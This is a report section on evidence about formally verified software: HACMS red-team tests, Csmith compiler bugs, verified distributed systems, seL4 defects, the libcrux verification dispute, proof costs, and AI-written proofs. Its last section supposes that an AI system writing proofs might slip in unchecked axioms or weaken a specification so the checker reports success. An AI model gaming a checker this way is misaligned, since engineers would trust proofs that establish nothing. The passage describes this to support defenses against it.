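The helicopter test is more relevant to the example gateway, because the hostile software was already inside. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect safe flight. The article mentions one safety pilot, who never touched the controls. DARPA writes that two test pilots were aboard for the final attack and that the team was willing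 to risk the pilots' lives. This shows how confident the team was, but it isn't further evidence that the software was secure.

HACMS didn't test attacks on the hardware or attacks that required physical access to the quadcopter, and radio jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The red team was asked to disrupt the quadcopter, so the team's failure is weak evidence about whether one program could leak secrets to another, which is the main worry at the gateway.

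It's also hard to tell how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter accepted commands from strangers, and ordinary authentication would probably have stopped the attack that the red team demonstrated. The Ivory language was designed to prevent memory errors in any program written in it. The test therefore supports the redesign as a whole, and the proofs were one part of that.

Anderson's warning about friendly attackers also applies here. If an observer initially thought the rebuilt quadcopter had an 80% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and that the red team had a 50% chance of finding such a flaw if it existed, the team's failure should lower the observer's estimate only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. A Level 5 attacker would be much more likely to find any such flaw.

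In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), a member of the team that deployed seL4 on the quadcopter, announced that seL4 had defeated them "comprehensively". He didn't say in the announcement how many people tried or for how long, so it adds little to the evidence from the six-week tests.

### Random programs for C compilers

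Automated tests can run on a compiler continuously, so they can cover more cases than a red team can try in six weeks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested C compilers automatically with a program called Csmith.

1. Csmith writes a random C program that calculates with its variables and prints a checksum of the results.
2. Several compilers translate the program.
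3. A script runs the translations and compares the checksums. If one compiler disagrees with the rest, it is probably wrong.

This works only if the random program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operations whose behavior is undefined, such as following a null pointer, and 52 for which the compiler may choose among several behaviors. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding programs whose results depend on these operations.

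In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. The eight bits used to store 255 can also represent −1, which may explain the mistake. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reported bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release.

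One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces does the same as the C program. Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert too, including some that silently produced wrong code, but these were in parts that the proof didn't cover. They report that CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs they had found in every other compiler. The middle end is the part of a compiler that transforms and optimizes a program between reading it and writing machine code. By early 2011, the version of CompCert in development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time.

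The Csmith tests are some of the best evidence that verification works, because the verified and unverified compilers were tested in the same way. But Csmith couldn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings, recursion or dynamic memory, so the six years of testing are no evidence about those features. CompCert also performs fewer optimizations than GCC, which leaves fewer places for bugs. The bugs in CompCert's unproved parts could have put a flaw into a correct program, so Fisher and colleagues overstate the case when they write that its proof ensures "the absence of exploitable bugs in the compiler".

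### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service keeps running if one crashes. The servers need a protocol to agree on the order of changes, and such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it with tools that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and caused operating system errors.

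The study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what it calls the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. It found none in the protocols, although it looked specifically for protocol bugs.

Verdi had a shim bug that would be serious in a guard. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them in the client's data, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. The server then sent two answers where the client expected one, and later requests received the wrong answers. Fonseca and colleagues suggest stating the length of each piece of data before the data itself, as the gateway's answer format does.

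Another bug caused data loss after a crash. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data and read it back when it restarted. If the operating system temporarily failed to open the file, perhaps because too many other files were open, Verdi treated the snapshot as missing and started without it, so the verified protocol ran correctly but on the wrong data.

One shim bug appeared in code generated from a verified function. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory while building a very long list of missing entries. The proof covered which entries the function should return, but not how much memory it needed. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang, which defeats the purpose of keeping several copies.

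The bugs in the specifications were harder to notice because they caused no failures. IronFleet contains code that stops a server from carrying out a request again if the network delivers it twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and IronFleet still passed verification. Its developers replied that they knew the specification didn't require this protection and that their definition of correctness didn't include it. The reply is reasonable, but a bank that relied on the proof could still have paid somebody twice if that code failed. In Chapar, a check in a sample client tested something the program had just established, so it could never fail.

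All three tool bugs were in IronFleet. Two could make the tools accept incorrect programs, for example when an operating system signal arrived at the wrong moment. The third prevented verification from running.

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One technique, negative testing, automatically disables pieces of the program and checks whether verification then fails. If verification still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the disabled piece. The gateway's designers could apply this technique by removing the filter's check for open requests. If the proof still succeeded, their theorem would be missing a condition.

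For comparison, they also examined known bugs in mature unverified systems and found that many were in the protocols. Jones (2017) objected on a mailing list that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods, to see which method produces the most reliable software for the same resources. This is a good objection, and the study doesn't answer it. A formal specification alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent bugs, though. In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, Antithesis, a company that sells testing, reports bugs in programs that implement Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft has a formal specification, but nobody had verified the code of these programs.

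### Defects found in seL4

seL4 has the longest public record of any system discussed here. The clean record that its developers claim applies only to the verified code, and some of the defects found since 2024 were in the parts of "verified configurations" that the proofs only assume to be correct.

seL4's release notes for version 13.0.0 (2024) report a crash in an unverified configuration that runs virtual machines on several Arm cores. The same version fixed a crash in cache maintenance on 64-bit Arm processors, which, according to Gerwin Klein (2024), went back to version 5.0.0.

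seL4's release notes for version 14.0.0 (2025) describe a critical flaw in unverified configurations that run virtual machines on x86 processors. A program with the right to create kernel objects could crash the entire system. The flaw had been there since version 4.0.0, until an engineer at Neutrality, a company that builds a cloud platform on seL4, reported and fixed it.

The three security fixes in seL4's release notes for version 16.0.0 (2026) show how misleading the word "verified" can be for a configuration.

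- A program could ask the kernel to clear cached data for a page that was no longer mapped. The kernel then used an invalid address and crashed the system. The developers rate this as critical. It affected verified configurations on 32-bit Arm in all earlier versions, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works.
- When the kernel switched between programs on Arm, it didn't properly save a register that holds the result of an address lookup. One guest operating system could overwrite the value that another was about to read. This also affected verified configurations, because the proofs treat switching as an assumption.
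- On x86, a hostile virtual machine and the program that managed it could together make the kernel run code of their choice. This would have ended all isolation on the machine, but it affected only unverified configurations.

In 2025, a program could crash the kernel in its 32-bit Arm configuration, even though that configuration was verified. The program needed permission to rearrange memory mappings, and the project's tools for building fixed systems don't give components that permission. The gateway's filter, built with those tools, would probably have been safe, thanks to how the designers configured the system rather than to the kernel proof.

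Verification also helped find defects. While proving the integrity of a 64-bit Arm configuration for virtual machines, two people independently discovered that the kernel could undo changes to a virtual machine's timer settings. Proofs for new configurations also revealed several problems that were fixed in version 16.0.0.

The most relevant recent test came with seL4 version 17.0.0, released after July 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports an audit of code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations, as well as fixes in unverified configurations. The Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the problems but doesn't say how many or how Anthropic found them. Anthropic (2026) separately lists 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that its AI models found in software in the year to November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of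 those. If attackers have similar models, they can look for flaws in the unproved parts of a verified system without needing people patient enough to read the code.

### Where the faults were

The table sorts the cases by the location of the fault, and includes the WPA2 handshake as an example of an oversimplified model.

| Location | What testers or developers found | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
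| Code or protocol logic covered by the proof | No known violation of what was proved in seL4, the three distributed systems or CompCert's middle end | None |
| Specification | One gap in IronFleet and one useless check in Chapar | Faulty programs could pass verification |
| Model of the protocol | No repeated third message in the 2005 model of WPA2 | The proof missed the key-reinstallation attack |
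| Verification tools | Three bugs in IronFleet | Two could let incorrect programs pass |
| Interface to the network, disk and operating system | Eight bugs in Verdi and three in Chapar, including the one in generated code | Crashes, hidden commands and lost data |
| Unproved code in a verified product | Parts of CompCert; cache maintenance and program switching in seL4 | Wrong machine code, system crashes and altered register values |
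| Unverified configurations | seL4 with virtual machines on x86, or on several Arm cores | Crashes and an escape from a virtual machine |
| Compiler | One seL4 system call miscompiled by GCC 14.2 on RISC-V | Wrong machine code from correct source code |
| Hardware | Meltdown and Spectre, for which seL4's release notes for version 9.0.0 (2018) list countermeasures on x86 | Possible leaks from memory that programs shouldn't be able to read |

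HACMS has no row because the red team found no way into the rebuilt quadcopter, and so there is no fault to locate.

The empty first row is impressive because people did look for bugs there. Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs for months, and Csmith tested CompCert's proved and unproved parts together. But the 2026 seL4 audit deliberately concentrated on code outside the proofs, so its results can't show that the proved code has fewer bugs.

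The interface faults are more worrying because the interface code was so small. In the distributed systems, it was usually a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim bugs. With only three systems, this may be a coincidence, but it supports verifying the code that receives and sends messages as well as the filter's central check.

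All this evidence comes from a few systems that their own builders chose to verify. The builders probably chose small designs well suited to proof, and outsiders could study the systems because the code was public. None of the systems is a cross-domain guard, although the quadcopter's message check does a similar job. Outsiders can't add commercial guards to the table because of the secrecy that Daughety and colleagues complained about.

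The comparisons are weak too. HACMS compared a careful redesign with a hobby aircraft that had no security, and the Csmith study compared CompCert with much larger compilers. None of these studies ran anything like the experiment needed to answer Jones's objection. In that experiment, two equally skilled teams would build the same guard with the same budget. One would write proofs, and the other would spend the money on a memory-safe language, code review and testing. A third team would then attack both guards without knowing which was which.

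## Why were bugs found in formally verified cryptographic libraries?

Cryptographic code suits verification because an official standard defines what each function should compute. Cryspen, a company that sells high-assurance software and services, maintains two open-source Rust libraries. libcrux provides ciphers, hash functions, signatures and key exchange. hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to the holder of a public key. The messaging app Signal uses both libraries. OpenMLS, a library for encrypted group messaging, depends on hpke-rs.

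In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, of the security company Symbolic Software, began publishing flaws in these libraries. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in code without proofs, and four were in the specifications and proofs themselves. (The paper's current version calls the maker "CE Labs" where earlier versions say Cryspen. They are the same company.)

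### How Rust code gets a proof

Many of libcrux's older algorithms come from HACL\*, a library that grew out of Project Everest. Researchers wrote and verified HACL\* in F\*, a language for both programs and proofs, and tools translate the result into C or Rust. Two newer algorithms are designed to resist quantum computers: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Cryspen's developers instead write these directly in Rust, and a tool called hax translates the Rust into F\* for verification.

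Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* describes the translation in three stages.

1. hax takes the program from the Rust compiler once the compiler has worked out the type of every value.
2. A series of 35 steps rewrites loops, changing variables and other features as pure functions.
3. hax writes the result in F\*, along with the developers' statements of what each function must do.

F\* then works out what must be true for those statements to hold, much as Amazon's team did for its contracts, and the solver Z3 checks it. The proof covers the translated code, so it applies to the Rust program only if hax translated that program faithfully, and nobody has verified hax's 35 steps.

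### Decryption failures in Signal

Signal's post-quantum ratchet keeps replacing a conversation's keys, so a stolen key soon becomes useless. It uses libcrux's ML-KEM, which Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes as formally verified for functional correctness and other properties. Kobeissi attributes real decryption failures in the ratchet to a "cross-backend endianness bug" in unverified code. A backend is a version of an algorithm for one kind of processor, and endianness is the order in which a program stores the bytes of a number. A program that reads a two-byte number 1 in the wrong order gets 256.

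Signal's design has an obvious point where such a mismatch could cause a failure. Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* explains that an ML-KEM ciphertext has two parts, and that the sender can compute the first before having the recipient's complete public key. The sender therefore has to save the unfinished calculation and complete it later. Signal's *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5*, a packaged copy of the ratchet's code, stores this state as a plain string of bytes. If one backend wrote the state and another read it in the opposite order, the two phones would end up with different keys. This is probably what happened, though a mismatch at another point where numbers are converted to bytes would have the same effect.

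Cryspen claims to have proofs for *libcrux-ml-kem* that cover arithmetic, serialization (turning numbers into bytes) and the general ML-KEM algorithm. The claim applies to the portable backend and the one that uses Intel's AVX2 instructions, but not to the Arm backend. Even complete proofs for all three might not have revealed the mismatch, because the ML-KEM standard doesn't define a half-finished state. Two backends can both follow the standard perfectly and still save that state differently. To rule this out, someone would have to state and prove that any backend can finish what another has started.

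In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different ML-DSA keys from the same starting value on two Arm computers. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), some Arm processors lack an instruction that libcrux uses for SHA-3 hashes, and the replacement code passed the wrong arguments. The corrupted hashes led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. The proofs didn't cover the replacement code, and the developer's tests never ran it because his own Arm machines had the instruction.

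### A counter that returned to zero

HPKE numbers the messages in a session and derives each message's nonce from its number. The standard allows numbers of up to 96 bits, but hpke-rs stored them in 32. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), the code checked for overflow by comparing the counter with a limit too large for any 32-bit number to reach. In debug builds, which developers use for testing, the program would have stopped with an error. In release builds, which users run, the counter silently went back to zero after 4,294,967,296 messages, and the next message reused the first one's nonce with the same key.

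The consequences resemble those of the WPA2 attack. With the cipher AES-GCM, an attacker can recover the key that authenticates messages and forge new ones. With ChaCha20-Poly1305, combining two ciphertexts with ⊕ cancels the encryption, as it did for the two gatehouse replies. Two servers that exchange 1,000 messages a second would reach the limit of four billion in 50 days, though nobody sends that many chat messages in one session. Symbolic Software found this flaw by reading the code, and reports no case in which a nonce repeated.

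As with WPA2, a proof of the cipher couldn't have caught this bug, because the caller has to avoid repeating nonces, and nobody had proved that hpke-rs did. But if hax had been run on hpke-rs, it would have turned the counter's "+ 1" into an addition that must be proved not to overflow, and F\* would probably have rejected it.

Another fault was in code wrapped around a verified cipher. The AES-GCM function in libcrux correctly reported an error for a damaged message, but the wrapper turned the error into a crash, so one such message could stop the whole program. The file already contained the correct error handling, but it was commented out.

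### Four faults in the specifications and proofs

Cryspen replied on February 12 with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and that he would be very interested in any that verification should have caught. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three faults in Cryspen's ML-KEM implementation.

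The simplest is a wrong constant. ML-KEM shortens its messages by rounding numbers from 0 to 3,328 down to *d* bits, and the recipient has to expand them again. To expand *x*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program that can only round down gets the same result by first adding half the divisor:

correct: (3329*x* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*

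Cryspen's specification: (3329*x* + 1664) / 2^*d*

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It belongs in the compression function just above, which divides by 3,329, and its author apparently used it for both. For *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. (Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly in claiming that every input comes out wrong for every *d* in use. For *d* = 11, both formulas turn 0 into 0.)

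The second fault concerns a transform that ML-KEM uses to multiply polynomials faster. The specification added a transformed polynomial to untransformed ones without first reversing the transform, so the sum was meaningless.

In both cases the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong, so these mistakes didn't harm users. Trying to complete the proof would have exposed them, because nobody can prove that correct code matches an incorrect specification. But F\* lets developers "admit" a module, which means accepting its statements without checking them. Cryspen's build admitted the module that should have linked the code to the specification.

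The third fault was a false lemma about a function that extracts 12-bit numbers. These can be as large as 4,095, but the lemma was that each fits into a single bit. The author had probably copied it from the one-bit version. Cryspen's status file listed the module as fully verified, but the header of the source file gave it a weaker status, and by default the build accepted the module without checking its proofs because they were slow. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that enabled those checks. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code has been reverified. For this module, Symbolic Software's account is more convincing because it quotes the build settings.

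Symbolic Software (2026) later reported a fourth fault, in ML-DSA. Cryspen's proofs rely on axioms that describe how Intel's AVX2 instructions behave. One axiom described a multiplication incorrectly, so the conclusions of proofs that relied on it could have been false.

Kobeissi places all four in "formally verified specification and proof code", which is an odd label because F\* had accepted these statements without checking them. Bhargavan's sentence holds if "verified code" means running code with a checked proof, since none of the thirteen faults is clearly in such code. But that reading makes the claim much weaker, because anyone who relied on the status file would have overestimated how much code had a checked proof.

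### Gaps in the translation

The second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), examines whether a proof checked in F\* applies to the original Rust program. It presents five small programs that compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without warnings, even though their F\* versions omit or distort something important for security. Kobeissi wrote these programs himself to demonstrate weaknesses in hax, so they are not examples of bugs in libcrux.

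| Gap | What Kobeissi demonstrated | What would have to go wrong in a real library |
|---|---|---|
| Loops that run until a condition holds | hax gives the loop a countdown fixed at zero, but F\* requires it to fall, so F\* can prove nothing about the loop's result | A faulty loop in ML-DSA signing, which could reveal the secret key after about 1,000 signatures |
| Overflow | In the F\* version the program stops, but a release build carries on with a wrong number | Code that passes in numbers larger than the proof allows. Symbolic Software claims that such code exists |
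| Assumptions written by developers | One false assumption contradicts the code, and F\* then accepts every later claim in the function | A careless or malicious developer who adds such an assumption |
| Operations without a definition | F\* knows that rotating bits returns a number, but not which number | A cipher that rotates by the wrong amount |

Three of the five programs passed F\*'s full check. The two with open-ended loops failed because of an unrelated limitation of F\*. A real project would have to admit them (accept them without proof), which is at least a visible warning sign. The last row is the least worrying because a cipher with the wrong rotations would fail the standard test vectors, which are published inputs with known outputs.

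The first gap matters most because both ML-KEM and ML-DSA contain such loops. Kobeissi told hax's maintainers about it before publication and says the countdown can be fixed with a one-line change. He acknowledges that hax gives genuine proofs for simple functions whose loops run a fixed number of times. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), a report on work with hax and similar tools, mentions the reported gaps and covers only such functions.

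### Cryspen's side

Bhargavan wrote that libcrux's guarantees extend only to its verified modules, and that users also have to trust the Rust compiler, hax, F\*, the system libraries and the unverified code in between. Cryspen tests on only a few mainstream platforms. In its *libcrux* documentation, Cryspen labels some parts of the library as mostly unverified and warns that the Rust functions programs use to call HACL\* code may be unverified too. It doesn't claim there that compiled programs resist side channels, and it describes the whole library as a pre-release that users should discuss with the maintainers before using in production.

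Bhargavan considers it normal to find faults in the specifications and unverified code around a proof. By his count, HACL\* contains 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified C, for example in the handling of byte order. These are a maintainer's own figures, but they fit what Fonseca and colleagues found in distributed systems.

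He conceded two of the flaws that Symbolic Software had listed, including the faulty SHA-3 replacement, which he had written. He also announced clearer documentation and clearer rules for security advisories. Under its *Security Policy*, Cryspen now treats any bug as a potential vulnerability, and since February 2026 it has promised an advisory for every release that fixes bugs. In effect, the company admitted that its earlier practice was inadequate. According to Symbolic Software, an outside developer had filed the only advisory for the SHA-3 fault.

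Bhargavan's reply didn't mention hpke-rs or its repeating nonce, although Cryspen addressed that flaw in a separate advisory, *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen also closed Kobeissi's proposed fixes, blocked his account, accused him of bad faith and then adopted the fixes. In the reply, Bhargavan asks reviewers to be patient and work constructively with Cryspen. Cryspen's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), published the same day, credits Kobeissi as the first to report two of the flaws.

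Both companies have money at stake. Cryspen's business depends on the reputation of verified software. Symbolic Software sells security audits and formal verification, and has since released hpke-ng, a rival to hpke-rs that it advertises as faster. Readers can check the central technical claims without trusting either company, since confirming that the constant is wrong takes one line of arithmetic. Symbolic Software's later tests also support Cryspen on one point. Version 0.0.8 of libcrux passed 54 of 78 ML-KEM tests and failed none, with the rest skipped (Symbolic Software, 2026).

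### Stating the boundary

Much of the dispute is about the words "formally verified". An older description of Cryspen's *libcrux*, in a copy of Firefox's source code, calls it "a formally verified cryptographic library". The newer documentation more carefully describes libcrux as using formally verified code and including Rust code verified with hax. The older wording can lead users to assume that the whole library has proofs, and a disclaimer in each part's documentation doesn't reliably correct that assumption, particularly when the status file is wrong.

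Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they managed these failures through systematic documentation, automatic proof runs and clear statements of scope. This suggests that developers should generate the list of verified modules from the build itself. The list would then show the 12-bit function as admitted, regardless of what anyone had entered in a status file.

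As Potts and colleagues proposed, the maker should also state what the proof assumes, which here includes how other code uses the cipher. An engineer who reads only "This cipher is formally verified" has no reason to look at the message counter. If the maker instead writes "This cipher is correct for every nonce, and the calling program must never repeat one," the engineer knows to check whether the counter can repeat a nonce.

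## What does verification cost, and do AI-written proofs change it?

Proofs take a lot of expert time, which is probably the main reason that libcrux, seL4 and Amazon's isolation engine still contain unproved code. seL4's developers published detailed figures on the effort their proofs took. If AI systems can do most of the proof work, far more of a cross-domain system could be worth proving.

### What seL4 cost

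Klein and colleagues measured the work in person-years (one person working for a year). Some of the figures are rough estimates.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Building reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving that the design meets the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code meets the design | 3 |
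| Proving a faster path for messages | 0.4 |
| Proving integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Connecting the C code to the binary | 2 |
| Specifying and proving the description of access rights | 2 |

The total effort was about 31 person-years, of which 2.2 went into the kernel itself. Each line of kernel code has about 48 lines of specification and proof.

The kernel and its functional correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6. EAL6 is the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, and even the highest level, EAL7, doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code. The security proofs added only $78 per line, because the team could prove those properties about the short specification.

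They expected a team using the same methods on a new kernel to need eight person-years, or $127 per line. A standard estimating tool gives four person-years for an ordinary kernel of this size with no assurance. The comparison with EAL6 is rough because it sets one project's accounts against a rule of thumb, and because the $127 is a forecast. The forecast also assumes a team that already knows these methods, and few people do.

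Verification also improved the kernel. Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on another version had revealed 16 defects. The proof revealed another 144. Many were simple mistakes. On Arm processors, for example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code checked for a null value instead. Many of the defects could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

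Verification also reduces speed somewhat. The verified kernel takes 227 processor cycles to deliver a short message, while the team's fastest unverified version takes 188. The team could probably have verified the faster version too, but didn't always think it was worth the effort.

The 330,000 lines of models and proofs for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine give some idea of the scale of the verification work, but they can't be converted into person-years because the tools and the amount of automation differ from seL4's.

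### Why changing code breaks proofs

Most of the work in a large proof goes into invariants. In seL4, invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger refinement step. A change to one function can break an invariant that the proofs of many other functions rely on.

The example gateway's filter keeps a list of open request numbers and removes each one after sending the answer. The proof that each request gets at most one answer relies on an invariant of this kind, that no number is on the list twice. If a programmer adds a retry feature that lists a number again, removing one entry leaves the other, and the filter can send a second answer. The feature may take three lines of code, but somebody then has to change it or find a new proof of every theorem that used the invariant.

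Klein and colleagues give examples from several years of keeping seL4's proofs up to date.

| Change to the kernel | Size of the change | Work to repair the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimization | About a day's work | 2–3 days |
| A new system call that combines existing ones | A day's work | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months of work | 1.5–2 person-years |
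| Reply capabilities, which let a program answer one message and then disappear | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last row shows that the number of changed lines is a poor predictor of proof effort. The kernel creates and deletes reply capabilities in the middle of other operations, which broke basic assumptions about when capabilities can appear or disappear. Some conditions the team then tried to prove were false. Repairing the proofs took 17% of the original proof effort.

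After every change, an automated run rechecks all the proofs and shows which ones no longer work. In the proved code, the team also saves the time that other developers spend fixing implementation bugs.

These figures favor verifying components that rarely change. The gateway's filter could stay the same for years, whereas a company that serves AI models may want to update its inference software every week.

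### How well AI systems prove things about real code

AI systems' proofs of difficult theorems in pure mathematics are weak evidence that they can verify software. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that theorems about programs often take the form {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, where *P* is the precondition of the program *C* and *Q* is its postcondition. In one example from seL4, the human proof about an operation that swaps two capabilities has only three steps, but each uses tactics (commands that carry out part of a proof) and earlier lemmas written for this kind of work. A model that is good at algebra may not be able to choose the right ones.

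AI models have become better at proving seL4 theorems. An earlier project, Selene, proved 27.06% of a sample of 340. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a model called AutoReal-Prover proved 51.67% of a different set of seL4 theorems, so the comparison is inexact. The model also proved 53.88% of theorems from a group of other verification projects. It has only seven billion parameters and can run on an organization's own computers, which would matter to a guard's developers if their code were secret.

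The best measured results are for Verus, the tool for Rust that Amazon also uses. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes early tests, which used 150 small programs such as binary search. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) instead uses 849 proof tasks from real systems, including an operating system, a memory allocator and storage software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94% of them, at an average of 15 minutes and $13.65 per task. Running all 849 tasks cost about $11,600, a small fraction of one engineer's yearly salary. AutoVerus, an older proof-writing system, solved 20%. On the operating system tasks, Opus 4.5 solved 93% at $15.60 per task.

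AI can't necessarily do 94% of the work of verifying a system, because proving one property in a real project may require a network of supporting proofs that nobody has written yet. *SeVerus* (2026) criticizes the benchmark for leaving out this work. Its own benchmark divides 819 problems from six open-source projects into 10,095 tasks. All three models tested succeeded less often and cost more when given less of the surrounding proof material.

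If a new feature needs ten new lemmas, and an AI system has an independent 94% chance of proving each, it will prove all ten only 54% of the time. An engineer can prove the rest by hand, but those are likely to be the hardest. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) tested language models on two real projects in the Rocq proof assistant and found that they did worse on longer proofs and better when given related material from the project.

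Memorization may inflate the scores too. The seL4 proofs and the projects behind the Verus benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training. The verification company Galois raises this concern in *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* and wants tests that distinguish reasoning from remembered proof patterns. A fair test would use code that nobody has proved correct before.

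### Attempts on whole components

Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded project to verify the Linux kernel's code for the handshake of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. The code is about 1,200 lines of C. Galois will use AI with an established set of tools in Rocq, while another company, Math, Inc., tries the same task in the newer Lean. They want to prove that the code is memory-safe and follows the protocol's specification, which would close the gap between protocol and program that remains for most handshakes.

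At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines, excluding work on reusable tools, this would take one person about 16 months. Galois hopes AI will shorten that to days or weeks. In the announcement, Galois reports no result but promises a detailed account of the obstacles if the attempt fails.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports a more ambitious project, in which its author used AI agents to build and verify a complete system, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, in five weeks with ordinary consumer subscriptions. The author is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that other people could do the same. The layers also have different grades of verification, so the result isn't equivalent to having seL4's full set of proofs for each layer.

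In slides on work for DARPA, Collins Aerospace (2026) says the barriers to formal methods include poor scaling to real systems and tools designed for experts. Most engineers aren't specialists in formal methods, and the company is investigating whether ordinary product engineers could produce and maintain high-assurance systems with AI's help.

If AI systems did all of the proving, a verified kernel could take far less work to build. Designing and writing the seL4 kernel and its specifications took only 2.7 person-years. If good proof tools already existed, a similar project could therefore take less than the four person-years estimated for an ordinary kernel. No project has shown savings this large for a comparable kernel, and people would have to spend more time checking that the specification was right.

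### What to prove in AI infrastructure

RAND published a study in June 2026 on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by other researchers, has since suggested verified network equipment that limits how much data a machine, program or AI agent can upload, like the speed limit on the example gateway's exit link. It also suggests proving limits on how much information can pass between AI agents that share resources, and proving that audit logs are complete and unaltered.

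These targets are good choices because their specifications are short. "No more than a million bits leave in any second" fits on one line, though the code that enforces it is longer. The software that runs the models is a harder target. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build model-serving software with machine-checked guarantees. One of its concerns is isolation between customers whose requests run on the same GPU, which neither the seL4 proofs nor Amazon's cover.

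### Why an untrusted author can write a proof

ARIA, a British research agency, funds Keystone through a program and wrote in its call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". People can use AI-written proofs without trusting the AI because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

One step in the proof of the gateway's filter might use the facts that the text length *L* is at most 4,000, and that if *L* ≤ 4,000 then *L* + 7 ≤ 4,007. A fixed rule lets the author conclude that *L* + 7 ≤ 4,007. If an AI system writes *L* + 7 ≤ 4,000 instead, the checker rejects it because no rule produces that conclusion. It would reject the same step from a careless or hostile human author. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* points out that a clumsy proof does little harm, unlike a clumsy program, which runs slowly every time somebody uses it.

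The checker doesn't test whether the theorem is worth proving. An AI system might state the filter's theorem as "if the request is open and no requests are open, the filter sends only legal answers". Nothing can meet that condition, so the theorem is vacuously true of every program, including one that forwards everything. In practice, the contradiction may be spread over several definitions and hard to see. Engineers can look for it by requiring an example that meets all the conditions, or by using the negative testing that Fonseca and colleagues used.

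A specification can also be wrong without being vacuous. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the developer of a software testing library, describes substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and physical reality. AI-written proofs mainly help with the second. If the same AI system writes the specification and the proof, a person has to read the specification at least as carefully as before.

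Another danger is added axioms, which are statements that proof languages let developers accept without proof. This is how false statements remained in libcrux. An AI system that has learned to make the checker report success may use the same shortcut, or weaken the specification until it can be proved. Engineers should therefore keep the specification and the program in files that the AI system can't change. They should also have the tool list every assumption behind the final theorem, as Lean and Rocq can, and reject any that a person hasn't approved.

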